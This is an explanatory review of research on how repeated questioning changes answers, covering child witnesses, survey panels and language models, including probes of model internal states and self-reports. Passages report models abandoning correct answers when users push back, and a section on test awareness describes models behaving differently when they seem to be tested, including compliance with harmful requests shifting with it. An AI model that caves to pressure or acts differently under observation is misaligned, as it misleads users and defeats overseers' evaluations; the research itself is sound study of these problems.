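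Keeping its first answer can also help a model when that answer is right. Ni and Zou tested only such cases, so any model that kept its answer was correct, like most of the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. To find out whether a visible answer improves accuracy overall, they would also have to test cases where the model was wrong at first.

#### Telling coherence from persistence

Unrelated questions offer a simple test of whether coherence explains the effect of earlier answers, because coherence gives a model no reason to let one answer affect the other. This is why the results of *AMEL* are hard to explain as coherence. Questions with opposite meanings are more informative about a single opinion. A model that has said "yes" to a carbon tax should say "no" when asked whether the country should leave carbon emissions untaxed. If its earlier "yes" makes another "yes" more likely,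 the model is repeating the word rather than expressing the same opinion.

Researchers can test whether a model favours an answer because it is its own by changing the author named in the prompt, as they could with people. The two supposed authors must seem equally reliable, and researchers can state this in the prompt. If the model gives the answer equal weight in both cases, the answer could still persist, because the model might copy it whoever wrote it.

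For models that reason before answering, researchers can also leave the earlier reasoning in the context and remove only its conclusion. If the model is much less likely to change its answer when the conclusion is restored, a loss of useful reasoning can't explain the difference, because the reasoning is present in both cases. Researchers can then test the model with new evidence, as they do with people. A coherent model should revise its log-odds at least as far when its earlier answer is visible as when it is hidden.

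Most experiments leave out this kind of reasoning. Armstrong switched it off in the Qwen3 models, and Ni and Zou had models complete each statement in at most 12 tokens. A model with time to reason might notice that its earlier answer was wrong, or it might find a better defence of it. Armstrong's inserted answers also include some that a model would almost never give. If a model would say "no" 999 times in 1,000, its response to an inserted "yes" shows how the mechanism works but is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Kumaran and colleagues avoided that problem in their main experiment by using answers the models had actually given.

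## What being asked again tells the respondent

People usually repeat a question for a reason. A teacher who asks a pupil "What is seven times eight?" twice in a row probably didn't like the first answer. Someone who is asked the same question again may therefore conclude that their first answer was wrong, or that they are being tested, and change an answer they would otherwise have kept. This is also reactivity, but it works against commitment and copying, which make answers more stable.

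Probability theory gives a simple account of how much a repetition ought to matter. Suppose a questioner repeats a question with probability a after a wrong answer and with probability b after a right one. Then:

log-odds that the answer is right, after the repetition = log-odds before − ln(a/b)

If a pupil is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and the teacher repeats the question after 60 per cent of wrong answers but only 10 per cent of right ones, being asked again should lower the pupil's log-odds from 1.39 to −0.41, a probability of 40 per cent. If there are only two possible answers, the pupil should then switch. If the teacher repeats every question regardless of the answer, the two rates are equal, and a pupil who knows this should stay 80 per cent sure.

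### Children who are asked twice

Psychologists met this problem in research on conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. Jean Piaget asked children whether two rows of counters were the same, spread one row out, and asked again. Young children often said that the rows were now different. In 1974 Susan Rose and Marion Blank left out the first question, and six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly (ShortCutstv, 2011). Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant later confirmed in a larger experiment that children did better with a single question. The youngest children still made many mistakes with one question, so the repetition explains only part of their difficulty.

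*The effect of question repetition on young children's eyewitness testimony* (Krähenbühl, 2007) connects such results with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people expect what others say to be relevant and informative. An adult who has just heard the answer has no obvious reason to ask again unless something was wrong with it. The psychologist Michael Siegal suggested that children may also change their answers because they worry about making a bad impression, try to give the answer they think suits their age or sex, or misunderstand the words.

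#### Child witnesses

Official guidance in England and Wales warns interviewers that a child may take a repeated question as a sign that the first answer was wrong. Yet when Krähenbühl studied 95 police interviews with children aged 4 to 11 who alleged abuse, on average a quarter of the questions were repeats. Children responded to 55 per cent of the repeats with a new answer and to 20 per cent by adding to their earlier answer. A new answer need not contradict the old one. A child asked "And what happened then?" twice might say "I was crying" and then "I ran home", and both could be true.

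Researchers can check accuracy when they stage the event themselves. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9 watched a 15-minute presentation. A week later they answered 20 questions about it, each three times, and kept the same answer to only three-quarters of the questions. In *Does the Form of Question Repetition Have an Effect on Children's Recall*, Krähenbühl and Blades (2009) found that about a third of answers to repeated questions changed. In the experiments for Krähenbühl's thesis, most changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another.

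Some of these changes could be guesswork. A child who doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time, and in the 2006 study children changed more answers to questions they had no means of answering. But children who guessed afresh each time would change their answers as often at the third asking as at the second. Instead, children who changed an answer most often did so at the second asking and then kept the new one. Blades, Eiser and Krähenbühl (2009), in *The effect of repeated questioning on children's accuracy and consistency*, asked 156 children eight open-ended questions five times each. Correct answers became less common at the second asking but did not decline further after that.

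This pattern doesn't quite fit Grice's idea either, since asking a third time should cast doubt on the second answer as well. Perhaps the children had noticed by then that the interviewer repeated every question.

Pauline Howie and colleagues tested the inference directly in 2004 by telling half of the children in their experiment that the interviewer was repeating questions because of trouble with the recording. A child who believes this has no reason to doubt the first answer. According to Krähenbühl, the explanation did not reduce the total number of changes. However, it made four- and five-year-olds less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and made both them and the seven- and eight-year-olds more likely to correct a mistake. The children's inference therefore seems to explain some of the harmful changes, but not the general instability of their answers.

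The effect of repetition also depends on the form of the question. In 1991, Debra Poole and Lawrence White staged an argument over a pen in front of children and adults, then asked them the same questions about it three times. Accuracy fell mainly on closed questions, which offer a fixed choice such as "yes" or "no". A child who doubts their answer to an open question such as "What did he look like?" can add detail, but the only way to change a "yes" is to say "no".

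The effect of age varies between studies. In Howie's study, younger children changed their answers more than twice as often as older ones, but Finnish researchers found that older children changed theirs more often when the questions were misleading. They suggested that older children know more about the rules of conversation, and so are more likely to take a repeated question as a correction.

A changed answer is also poor evidence that a child is lying. In a 2007 study by Jodi Quas and colleagues, an adult touched some children harmlessly during a staged event, and the researchers told some of the others to lie and say they had been touched. The children who lied kept to their story when the interviewer repeated questions. The children who had been touched, and who told the truth, were the least consistent.

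#### Gudjonsson's measure of shifting answers

In 1983 the psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson created a test of how easily people change their account under questioning. The examiner reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The examiner then says firmly that the person has made mistakes and must answer all the questions again, more accurately. The test counts the misleading questions the person went along with in the first round (Yield) and the answers they clearly changed in the second (Shift).

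Shift measures how much people change their answers when an examiner criticises them and repeats the questions. The examiner criticises everyone, including people who made no mistakes, so the criticism contains no real information about any answer. Some people would change a few answers even if the examiner repeated the questions without comment, and the score doesn't separate those changes from the effect of pressure.

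### Re-asks, challenges and supplied answers in language models

A user can follow up a chatbot's answer in at least three ways: by repeating the question (a re-ask), by saying or implying that the answer was wrong without offering another (a bare challenge), or by proposing an answer, right or wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" was enough to make models change their answers and become less accurate. Other early studies often combined a challenge with a proposed answer, so they could not show which of the two changed the model's response.

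Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated them. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's next message:

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again, and change only if sure | 0 | 5 | 57% |
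| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| Correct answer, no criticism | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Correct answer and a challenge | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Wrong answer, no criticism | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Wrong answer and a challenge | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

The user's answer mattered most. Calling the model wrong barely increased the number of corrections when the message also contained the correct answer, and it reduced the damage when the message contained a wrong answer. When the user called it wrong without supplying an answer, the model lost 60 per cent of its right answers and corrected only 15 per cent of its wrong ones. Tran compares this to added randomness. The model also appeared to lose a few right answers after receiving the correct answer, but these were mostly scoring errors, because its first answer had been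 an acceptable variant.

In the first row, the user also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure, so the re-ask wasn't neutral. With "Again, briefly", the number of answers that switched between right and wrong rose from 5 to 16, still far below the 83 after a bare challenge.

Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 60 per cent and its second-best answer 10 per cent, and users challenge wrong answers three times as often as right ones. After a bare challenge, the first answer should fall to 33 per cent and the second-best should rise to 17. The model should become less confident but keep its answer, because the challenge doesn't favour any particular alternative. Tran challenged every answer, right or wrong, so in this experiment a challenge was no evidence of whether an answer was right, but the model couldn't have learned this from the conversation.

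#### Errors that survive a second question

All 81 wrong answers were still wrong after the first kind of re-ask. Tran then tried to correct them with a third message. Asking again corrected one answer, and continuing to ask had corrected two by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. An "I don't know" message with no answer in it corrected five. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 per cent of them, depending on the wording.

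Models given the option to abstain corrected none of the persistent errors. They abstained on 94 per cent of them, but also on 62 per cent of the answers that had been right both times. A fresh chat with only the original question corrected none either. This was to be expected, because the models always chose the most probable token and so would give much the same answer. But the errors occurred without an earlier answer in the context, so commitment to that answer cannot be their main cause.

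Tran repeated the test in two preregistered studies with more questions and other models. The table's last column gives the results for two ways of supplying the correct answer.

| Model | Persistent errors | Corrected by a re-ask | Corrected in a fresh chat | Corrected by the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 1% | 0% | 78% and 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 92% and 94% |
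| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 89% and 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 72% and 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 92% and 90% |

Tran had decided beforehand that a correction rate of 15 per cent without a supplied answer would count against the main finding. No message without an answer reached that rate under the planned scoring. Under an alternative scoring method, Llama reached exactly 15 per cent with the "I don't know" message, though some of those answers had already been correct by that method. Mistral's figures for supplied answers are too high because it sometimes named the correct answer but rejected it. When a language model read Mistral's full responses, its two rates fell to 55 and 25 per cent.

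In a more realistic test, the third message contained one sentence from a document about the question. When that sentence contained the correct answer, the models corrected 67 to 76 per cent of their persistent errors, compared with 2 to 12 per cent when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also led the models to abandon right answers, and the share they kept ranged from 30 to 78 per cent across the four models. An irrelevant sentence after a right answer may work like a hint that the answer needs correcting.

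Asking again can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer rose by 0.14. A researcher could therefore report either a loss or a gain in confidence from the same conversations. The fall in stated confidence did not generalise, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 stated confidence rose.

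These experiments used short factual answers and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. None of the attempts to fix persistent errors involved prompting the model to reason step by step. A model that works through the problem again when simply asked again might find its mistake.

#### Questions with a slant

Many studies of changing answers use questions other than plain re-asks or explicit challenges. In *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) put 15 questions about one controversial topic to models that could use web searches. The questions pushed toward different answers, for example by asking whether coffee is bad for the heart after the model had described its benefits. GPT-4o-mini changed its stance about nine times per conversation, Llama 4 Maverick five times and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice.

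Another model judged the stance from each reply. A reply that lists the risks of coffee because the user asked about them may look critical even if the model would give the same overall verdict as before. The searches also brought in new pages. The results are therefore evidence that replies are sensitive to slanted questions and new material, but they do not measure the effect of repetition.

### Belief stability under repeated challenge

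Some of a model's answers withstand a challenge better than others, and confidence only partly predicts which. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as:

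stability of P = share of other statements x for which p(P | x) > t

Each x is a statement the model doesn't reject, p(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability among the statements that count as the model's beliefs. If p(P | x) stays above t for 88 of 100 such statements, P's stability is 0.88. Dies and colleagues used hidden-state probes to estimate these probabilities from the model's internal activations.

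They studied 12 models and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. How probable a belief was by itself explained less than half of the variation in stability. They then tested whether stability predicts behaviour. Each model judged a statement true or false and received three bare challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" Its earlier replies stayed in the conversation. If u(0) is the probability of its first answer and u(1), u(2) and u(3) are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, then:

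movement = (|u(1) − u(0)| + |u(2) − u(1)| + |u(3) − u(2)|) / 3

Dies and colleagues compared pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The 36 results are not independent, because the models judged the same statements.

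Movement is 0.10 whether the probability of the first answer goes from 0.90 to 0.80, back to 0.90 and then to 0.80, or falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.60, so movement alone doesn't show that the respondent gave in. The experiment had no neutral re-asks, so it can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of answering four times. Dies and colleagues also point out that stability isn't always good, since a respondent who keeps a wrong answer despite all evidence against it is highly stable.

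### Recognising a test

People can also infer from repeated questions that they are in a study, and even what it is about. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people in experiments usually want to be good participants, and look for clues to what the researcher hopes to find. He called these clues *demand characteristics*. To test how far participants would cooperate, Orne gave them a stack of 2,000 sheets of sums and told them to keep working until he came back. They were still working when he gave up after five and a half hours.

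Orne pointed out that people who take the same test before and after a treatment can easily guess that the researcher expects a change. If the panel member rates a carbon tax, reads an article in its favour and rates the tax again, she may raise her rating to be helpful. A wish to look consistent would instead keep her second rating close to her first. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, an earlier question reduced the effect of messages by about a fifth, so any wish to help was not the stronger influence there.

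Recognising a test can also make people present themselves in a better light, even if they have no particular hypothesis in mind. Someone asked one question about tidiness may treat it as small talk, but after twenty questions about tidiness, patience and kindness, it is fairly clear that somebody is assessing their character.

#### More questions, more desirable answers

Language models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models questions from a standard personality test and varied the number asked in one session. When asked more questions, the models described themselves in more socially desirable ways, for example as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's scores shifted by about 1.2 times the standard deviation of scores among people. Salecha and colleagues attributed the shift to the models recognising that the questions came from a personality test.

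Such evidence could build up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 100 is a personality test, and that each question of this kind is twice as likely in a test as in an ordinary chat. After five questions, the probability of a test is 24 per cent, and after ten it is 91 per cent. If answers depend on that probability, the respondent will answer a question differently when it comes tenth than when it comes first, even if no question is repeated.

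However, a longer session also has more earlier answers in its context. A model that has called itself calm may call itself cheerful partly because of that earlier answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a model the whole list of questions but none of its earlier answers. If its answers still became more desirable, the earlier answers could not be the cause.

#### Test-like wording and test awareness

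The models that Salecha and colleagues tested are now old, and later work has examined how reasoning models respond to other signs of a test. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks phrased as an exam and as an everyday request. The exam phrasing lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes by more than a thousand, but improved accuracy little or inconsistently. Praise for caution reduced confident mistakes, while praise for competence made answers shorter and riskier. But the exam-style prompts also asked the model to show its work, and that request, rather than recognition of a test, may explain the longer reasoning.

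Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found internal activity that accompanied remarks such as "the user might be testing me" in three models' written reasoning, and edited the models to strengthen or weaken it. In one of them, QwQ-32B, 17.7 per cent of responses showed signs of test awareness before editing. Strengthening the activity raised this to 57.9 per cent, and weakening it lowered it to 0.8 per cent.

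The editing changed how often the models carried out harmful requests. In plainly hypothetical tasks, more test awareness led to more compliance, which might be expected when nothing real seems to be at stake. In realistic tasks, the effect differed between models, and reducing awareness doubled compliance in Qwen3-32B. The edits may have changed more than the models' recognition of tests, but the results are still a reason not to assume that models always behave better when a conversation looks like a test.

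### When commitment meets a challenge

The pull of an earlier answer makes a respondent more likely to repeat it, and any hint that the answer was wrong makes them less likely to. A simple model adds the two effects:

log-odds of the first answer when asked again = log-odds at first + c − r

Here c is the pull of the earlier answer, and r is the doubt that the new message raises. If the probability of the first answer was 75 per cent and c is 1, these invented values of r give very different results:

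| Message | Doubt raised (r) | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I ask everyone this twice" | 0 | 89% |
| The same question, without comment | 0.2 | 87% |
| "Are you sure?" | 1 | 75% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 2.5 | 40% |

In the third row the two effects cancel out, so a researcher would find no reactivity even though both are strong. A different tone of voice, or a model trained to defer more to its users, could then change the result in either direction.

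The model helps explain why studies of repeated questioning disagree. A panel survey sends everyone the same questionnaire months apart, so the repetition raises little doubt, and most people have forgotten their earlier answer. This should make both c and r small, and most comparisons find that panels change attitudes little. A child in a police interview hears the question again within minutes, from an adult with authority, and may not know why.

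A language model may keep a visible answer almost every time or change it easily, depending on what it reads next. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o kept nearly all its visible answers until it read advice that disagreed with them. Tran found a similar pattern with messages that didn't supply another answer. Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 of its 119 right answers when told "Again, briefly" and 71 when told "I think that's wrong."

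## How a question changes a model's internal state

A question can change a language model's internal state before the model starts to answer. The model computes its answer from activations that depend on the question as well as the preceding text. Suppose a researcher chats with a model for an hour and then asks how happy it is. The researcher wants to know about the model's state during the conversation, but the question has already altered the state that produces the answer. In small open models, such answers contain little information about the state before the question.

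### How a hidden-state probe works

A hidden-state probe is a simple formula that reads a property from a model's activations without using its written answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be profoundly happy and once under instructions to be profoundly sad. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. They then divided each difference by its variance, so that activations that vary a lot for other reasons would not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This list of numbers is the probe's direction, v. The score of any other activations, h, is:

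score = h(1) × v(1) + h(2) × v(2) + …

Real models have many activations in each layer, but this example uses two. Suppose they average 4 and 10 in happy responses and 2 and 4 in sad ones, with variances of 1 and 9. The differences between the averages are 2 and 6. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 2 and 0.67, and scaling these to length 1 gives 0.95 and 0.32. The average happy response then scores 7.0 and the average sad one 3.2. A score of 5 means nothing by itself, so researchers compare scores within one model, usually in standard deviations.

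Martorell and Bianchi tested their probes in two ways. First, they steered the models by adding a probe's direction to the activations as the model wrote. Another model then compared responses steered in opposite directions and correctly picked, for instance, the happier one in 63 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the property. Second, they asked models to respond "in the happiest way possible" or the saddest, and removed that instruction before calculating the score. The scores differed as expected for every model and property, and the difference was significant in 31 of 32 cases. The probes therefore measure something about how happy or interested a response sounds. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether the models feel anything.

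#### Why a readable answer need not be a belief

A probe can predict what a model will write without having found a belief or a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a similar problem in models that reason in writing. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97 per cent of the time. A probe for the model's final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected by chance. A probe that works just before a model writes its answer may therefore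 be detecting the next word rather than a settled decision. But with a different model, task and type of probe, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate.

Changing a model's activations is a stronger test than reading them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how models plan rhymes by replacing the activations at one point in a couplet. A replacement had to make the model switch to a different rhyme to count as evidence that the model was using information stored at that point.

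### Readings before and after a rating question

Martorell and Bianchi studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations on topics from faucet repair to burnout, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After every reply, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to answer with only a number from 0 to 9 for, for example, how happy it was "right now". They calculated the rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

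They compared the rating with probe scores from before and after the question. They averaged the earlier score over the model's preceding reply and took the later one at the token where the answer begins. As a baseline, they used the score at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where the user had sent an ordinary message instead of the question. The table gives averages over the eight models. Shifts are in standard deviations of the baseline score, and links show how many standard deviations the rating changes when the probe score rises by one standard deviation.

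| Property | Shift after a question about the property | Shift after a question about reply length | Link between rating and score before the question | Link between rating and score after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −5.3 | −5.2 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +3.0 | +2.7 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Across all models and properties, the median shift was 3.1 standard deviations, ignoring direction. The probe score before the question explained 1.0 per cent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and the score after it explained 8.4 per cent. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores before the question fell.

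The link may be weak because the question was about "right now", while the earlier score described the previous reply. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked the model how it had felt while writing that reply. This raised the link with the earlier score by at most 0.05.

An experiment on one model, Llama 3.2 3B, gives more direct evidence. Steering the model only during its reply moved the probe scores for that reply by at least nine standard deviations, but moved the later ratings by no more than 0.05 points. Steering it only from the question onwards moved the ratings by between 0.5 and 1.9 points. The ratings therefore depended on activations along the steered directions, but mostly on those that came after the reply. The conversation before the question still had some effect, since the link between the rating and the later score grew stronger as conversations went on.

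#### Whether the shift is specific to the question

The question about reply length moved the scores just as far without mentioning feelings, so the shift can't come from asking about an emotion in particular. A new message alone doesn't explain the shift either, because the baseline score was also measured after a new message from the user.

Every inserted question asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and told the model to output nothing else, and this format may explain the changes in the scores. The instructions that defined boredom for the interest probe included keeping responses minimal, and a single digit is about as short as a response can be. The large fall in interest may therefore partly reflect the short answer the model was about to give. Martorell and Bianchi didn't vary the format, but they could test this explanation by asking for a sum and telling the model to output only the number.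 If the scores moved as far as before, the rating itself would not be responsible.

There is some sign of a more specific effect. The link between the wellbeing rating and the wellbeing score was 0.33 after the question about happiness, but only 0.07 when the score came from the copy with the question about length. However, the model computes the rating from the same activations that give the later score, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to output. The ratings were also not very specific. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own property in 9 of 32 cases, when chance would produce about 8. The models' ratings of their own state were related to their ratings of the user's state almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant".

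Whatever its cause, the shift is a problem for anyone who wants to know about the earlier conversation. But it isn't evidence of a lasting change, because Martorell and Bianchi discarded every copy and so did not measure whether a rating question left in the conversation would affect the model's state several turns later.

The experiment has other limits. The conversations were short, in English and with a simulated user, and the researchers used one main question wording for each property. They ran compressed versions of the models, which could affect both the probes and the ratings. They also did not test whether reasoning before the answer would make a difference. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the shift was slightly smaller in larger models, but the larger models' ratings did not follow the earlier state any better.

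### Emotion, confidence and judgement

Questions can have similar effects on people. Martorell and Bianchi cite Karim Kassam and Wendy Berry Mendes (2013), who found that asking people to report an emotion can change their physical response to it. They also cite Kit Double and Damian Birney (2019) on how asking people to judge their own thinking can alter the performance they are judging.

A model's confidence seems to depend less on the rating question than its affective ratings do. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Dharshan Kumaran and others found that models form a representation of confidence while answering, before any request for a rating, and retrieve it when the request comes. A confidence rating can therefore describe a representation that existed before the request, though perhaps inaccurately.

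In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then judge whether the answer was correct. A probe could partly tell correct answers from wrong ones before the request for a judgement, and it did better afterwards. The probability that it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.741 at the end of the answer, 0.812 after the request and 0.818 just before the verdict. Guessing would give 0.5. The increase between the end of the answer and the request occurred in all 14 combinations of model and test.

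About three quarters of the final advantage over guessing was therefore present before the request, and the request accounted for the rest. The request may have made the model evaluate its answer further. It may also have made an existing evaluation easier for the probe to read, especially since Jang and colleagues normally fitted the probe to activations just before the verdict.

They also found that a probe's score can fall when only the wording of the request changes. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the original probe's score fell to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 after they removed from the probe the directions in which activations change with the instructions. The judgement could still be read from the activations, but the original probe did not separate it from the way the model had to express it. Researchers could try the same correction on the affective probes to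 find out how much of the 3.1 standard deviations comes from the format of the question.

### Whether a secret choice exists before the question

A question might create the state it asks about. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which item it had chosen. In the number game, GPT-4o changed its answer on 43 per cent of turns, even with the temperature set to 0. Luo and colleagues treat these answers as measuring the model's internal belief, and conclude that its hidden goal drifts.

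Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that when a model seems to change a secret choice, it may never have made one. Suppose a researcher tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The transcript is the same in every run, so the model's activations are the same too. If the model then names 3 in one run and 8 in another, it can't have secretly chosen 3 in the first and 8 in the second. The difference must have arisen when the software sampled the final answer. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for cases where people mistake a later report of a choice for evidence of an earlier one.

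Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models were only told to choose, their later answers were spread over the ten options, and repeated questions produced changes like those Luo and colleagues had found. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the changes almost disappeared. The models could therefore maintain a secret choice that was in their context.

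In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof of a similar limit. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman, the secret word could be "cat" or "dog", and the player guesses the letter A. The model must reveal an A if the word is "cat" and say there isn't one if it is "dog". A model that sees only the public conversation gives each reply the same probability in both cases, so it can't reliably be right in both. Reasoning models may pick a word in their private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. In the experiments, chat models failed to stick to one word regardless of size, and private notes that carried over between turns restored consistency.

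#### The case for an earlier choice

These arguments rule out a secret choice that differs between identical conversations, but not one that is always the same. A model might settle on 7 whenever it reads a certain list, then answer every question as if its number were 7 without revealing it. Shkolnikov accepts that a model may strongly favour one number. If so, the changing answers in Luo and colleagues' games could reflect a real preference that shifted as the conversation grew.

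Models sometimes encode a choice before they express it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a reasoning model's activations whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They reversed the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, by steering the activations along the direction they had found. When the choice changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one.

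A similar experiment could settle the dispute over secret choices. Researchers would look for a signal at the word "DONE" that predicts which item the model later names, and change that signal to one for a different item. If a choice already exists by that point, the model's yes-or-no answers and its final answer should all match the new item, however the researchers word the last question. If the final answer depends on the wording and doesn't fit the earlier answers, the last question probably produced it.

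Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its answers close to its first one, which reduced changes from 37 to 14 per cent of turns. This result doesn't show whether the training stabilised a hidden choice or taught the model to answer the last question in the same way each time.

The argument applies best to arbitrary choices, such as picking one of ten numbers when nothing favours any of them. By contrast, training may have given a model a strong tendency to support a carbon tax before anyone asks about it. If the model has no such tendency, it may construct a view when asked, as people do with unfamiliar topics.

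### Self-reports in welfare assessments

Some developers assess whether their models might have experiences or interests that matter morally, partly by asking the models. Anthropic publishes these assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany its new Claude models. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compared the models' numerical self-reports of sentiment with readings from emotion probes, but Anthropic took those readings only after the question. The correlations were moderate at best. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the self-reports described the models' state before the question, because the question may have changed that state.

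Models often express doubt about their self-reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model called its self-reports unreliable 97 per cent of the time, saying it could not introspect. In *Fable and Mythos*, he describes Mythos 5 as heavily sceptical of its own reports too. These doubts are themselves self-reports, and training could have produced them whether or not they are accurate.

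It is unclear how far the results from small models apply to Claude. Martorell and Bianchi cite research by Jack Lindsey in which frontier models could sometimes detect concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations. This suggests that more capable models may have some access to their own states. But a model that can detect an inserted concept may still be unable to accurately rate its mood over the previous ten turns.

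Developers could test whether ratings reflect a model's state during a conversation by taking probe readings in ordinary conversations and checking whether later ratings follow them. They could also steer the model only until the question is asked and see whether the rating changes. Asking in a discarded copy would not solve the problem, because the question would still affect the answer in the copy. Until ratings pass such tests, both contented and unhappy ones are weak evidence of how a model was during a conversation.

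## Designing evaluations that ask repeatedly

Before asking the same question several times, a researcher has to decide whether the study is about the stance people have when nobody has asked them or the stance they have in a setting where questions accumulate anyway. A pollster who wants to know what the public thinks of a carbon tax needs the first, because most voters never fill in a questionnaire about it. A clinic that asks patients about their mood every week as part of their treatment needs the second. Similarly, a model that grades fifty essays in one conversation always has its earlier grades in its context. In the clinic and the grading conversation, carry-over is part of what the researcher should measure, because the situation never occurs without it.

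Researchers who want to measure the stance a person or model holds before being questioned have to keep earlier questions from influencing the final answer. If they want to measure the stance under repeated questioning, the study should use the number, spacing and wording of questions that occur in practice.

### Studies with people

The most direct method is to randomly choose some people not to ask. Suppose a panel of 5,000 people answers five rounds of questionnaires over two years. If the company randomly sorts them into five equal groups and asks each group the carbon-tax question in a different round, it can follow average support without asking anyone twice. However, it can't see which people changed their minds, and its estimates of change are less precise. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the change between two rounds is 0.09 if 1,000 different people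 answer each time, compared with 0.04 if the same 1,000 people answer both times and their answers have a correlation of 0.8. To measure reactivity as well, the company could ask a sixth group in every round and compare its last-round answers with those of the group first asked in that round.

All these people have filled in other questionnaires, so the comparison isolates the effect of this particular question. To measure the effect of panel membership as a whole, researchers need a sample of new recruits and the adjustments for dropout that panel studies already use.

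Longer gaps between questions help people forget their earlier answers. But they leave more time for beliefs to drift, and for people to look up a topic the questionnaire raised. Researchers therefore still need a comparison group that wasn't asked the earlier questions. They can also put the first question and the persuasive message in separate surveys, days apart and under different titles, so that fewer participants connect the two and guess what the study is testing.

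Researchers can also avoid the effect of a question by using records of what people do instead of asking them, such as petitions they sign or donations they make. These records are an imperfect guide to people's opinions because people can act for other reasons.

#### The MERIT guidance for trials

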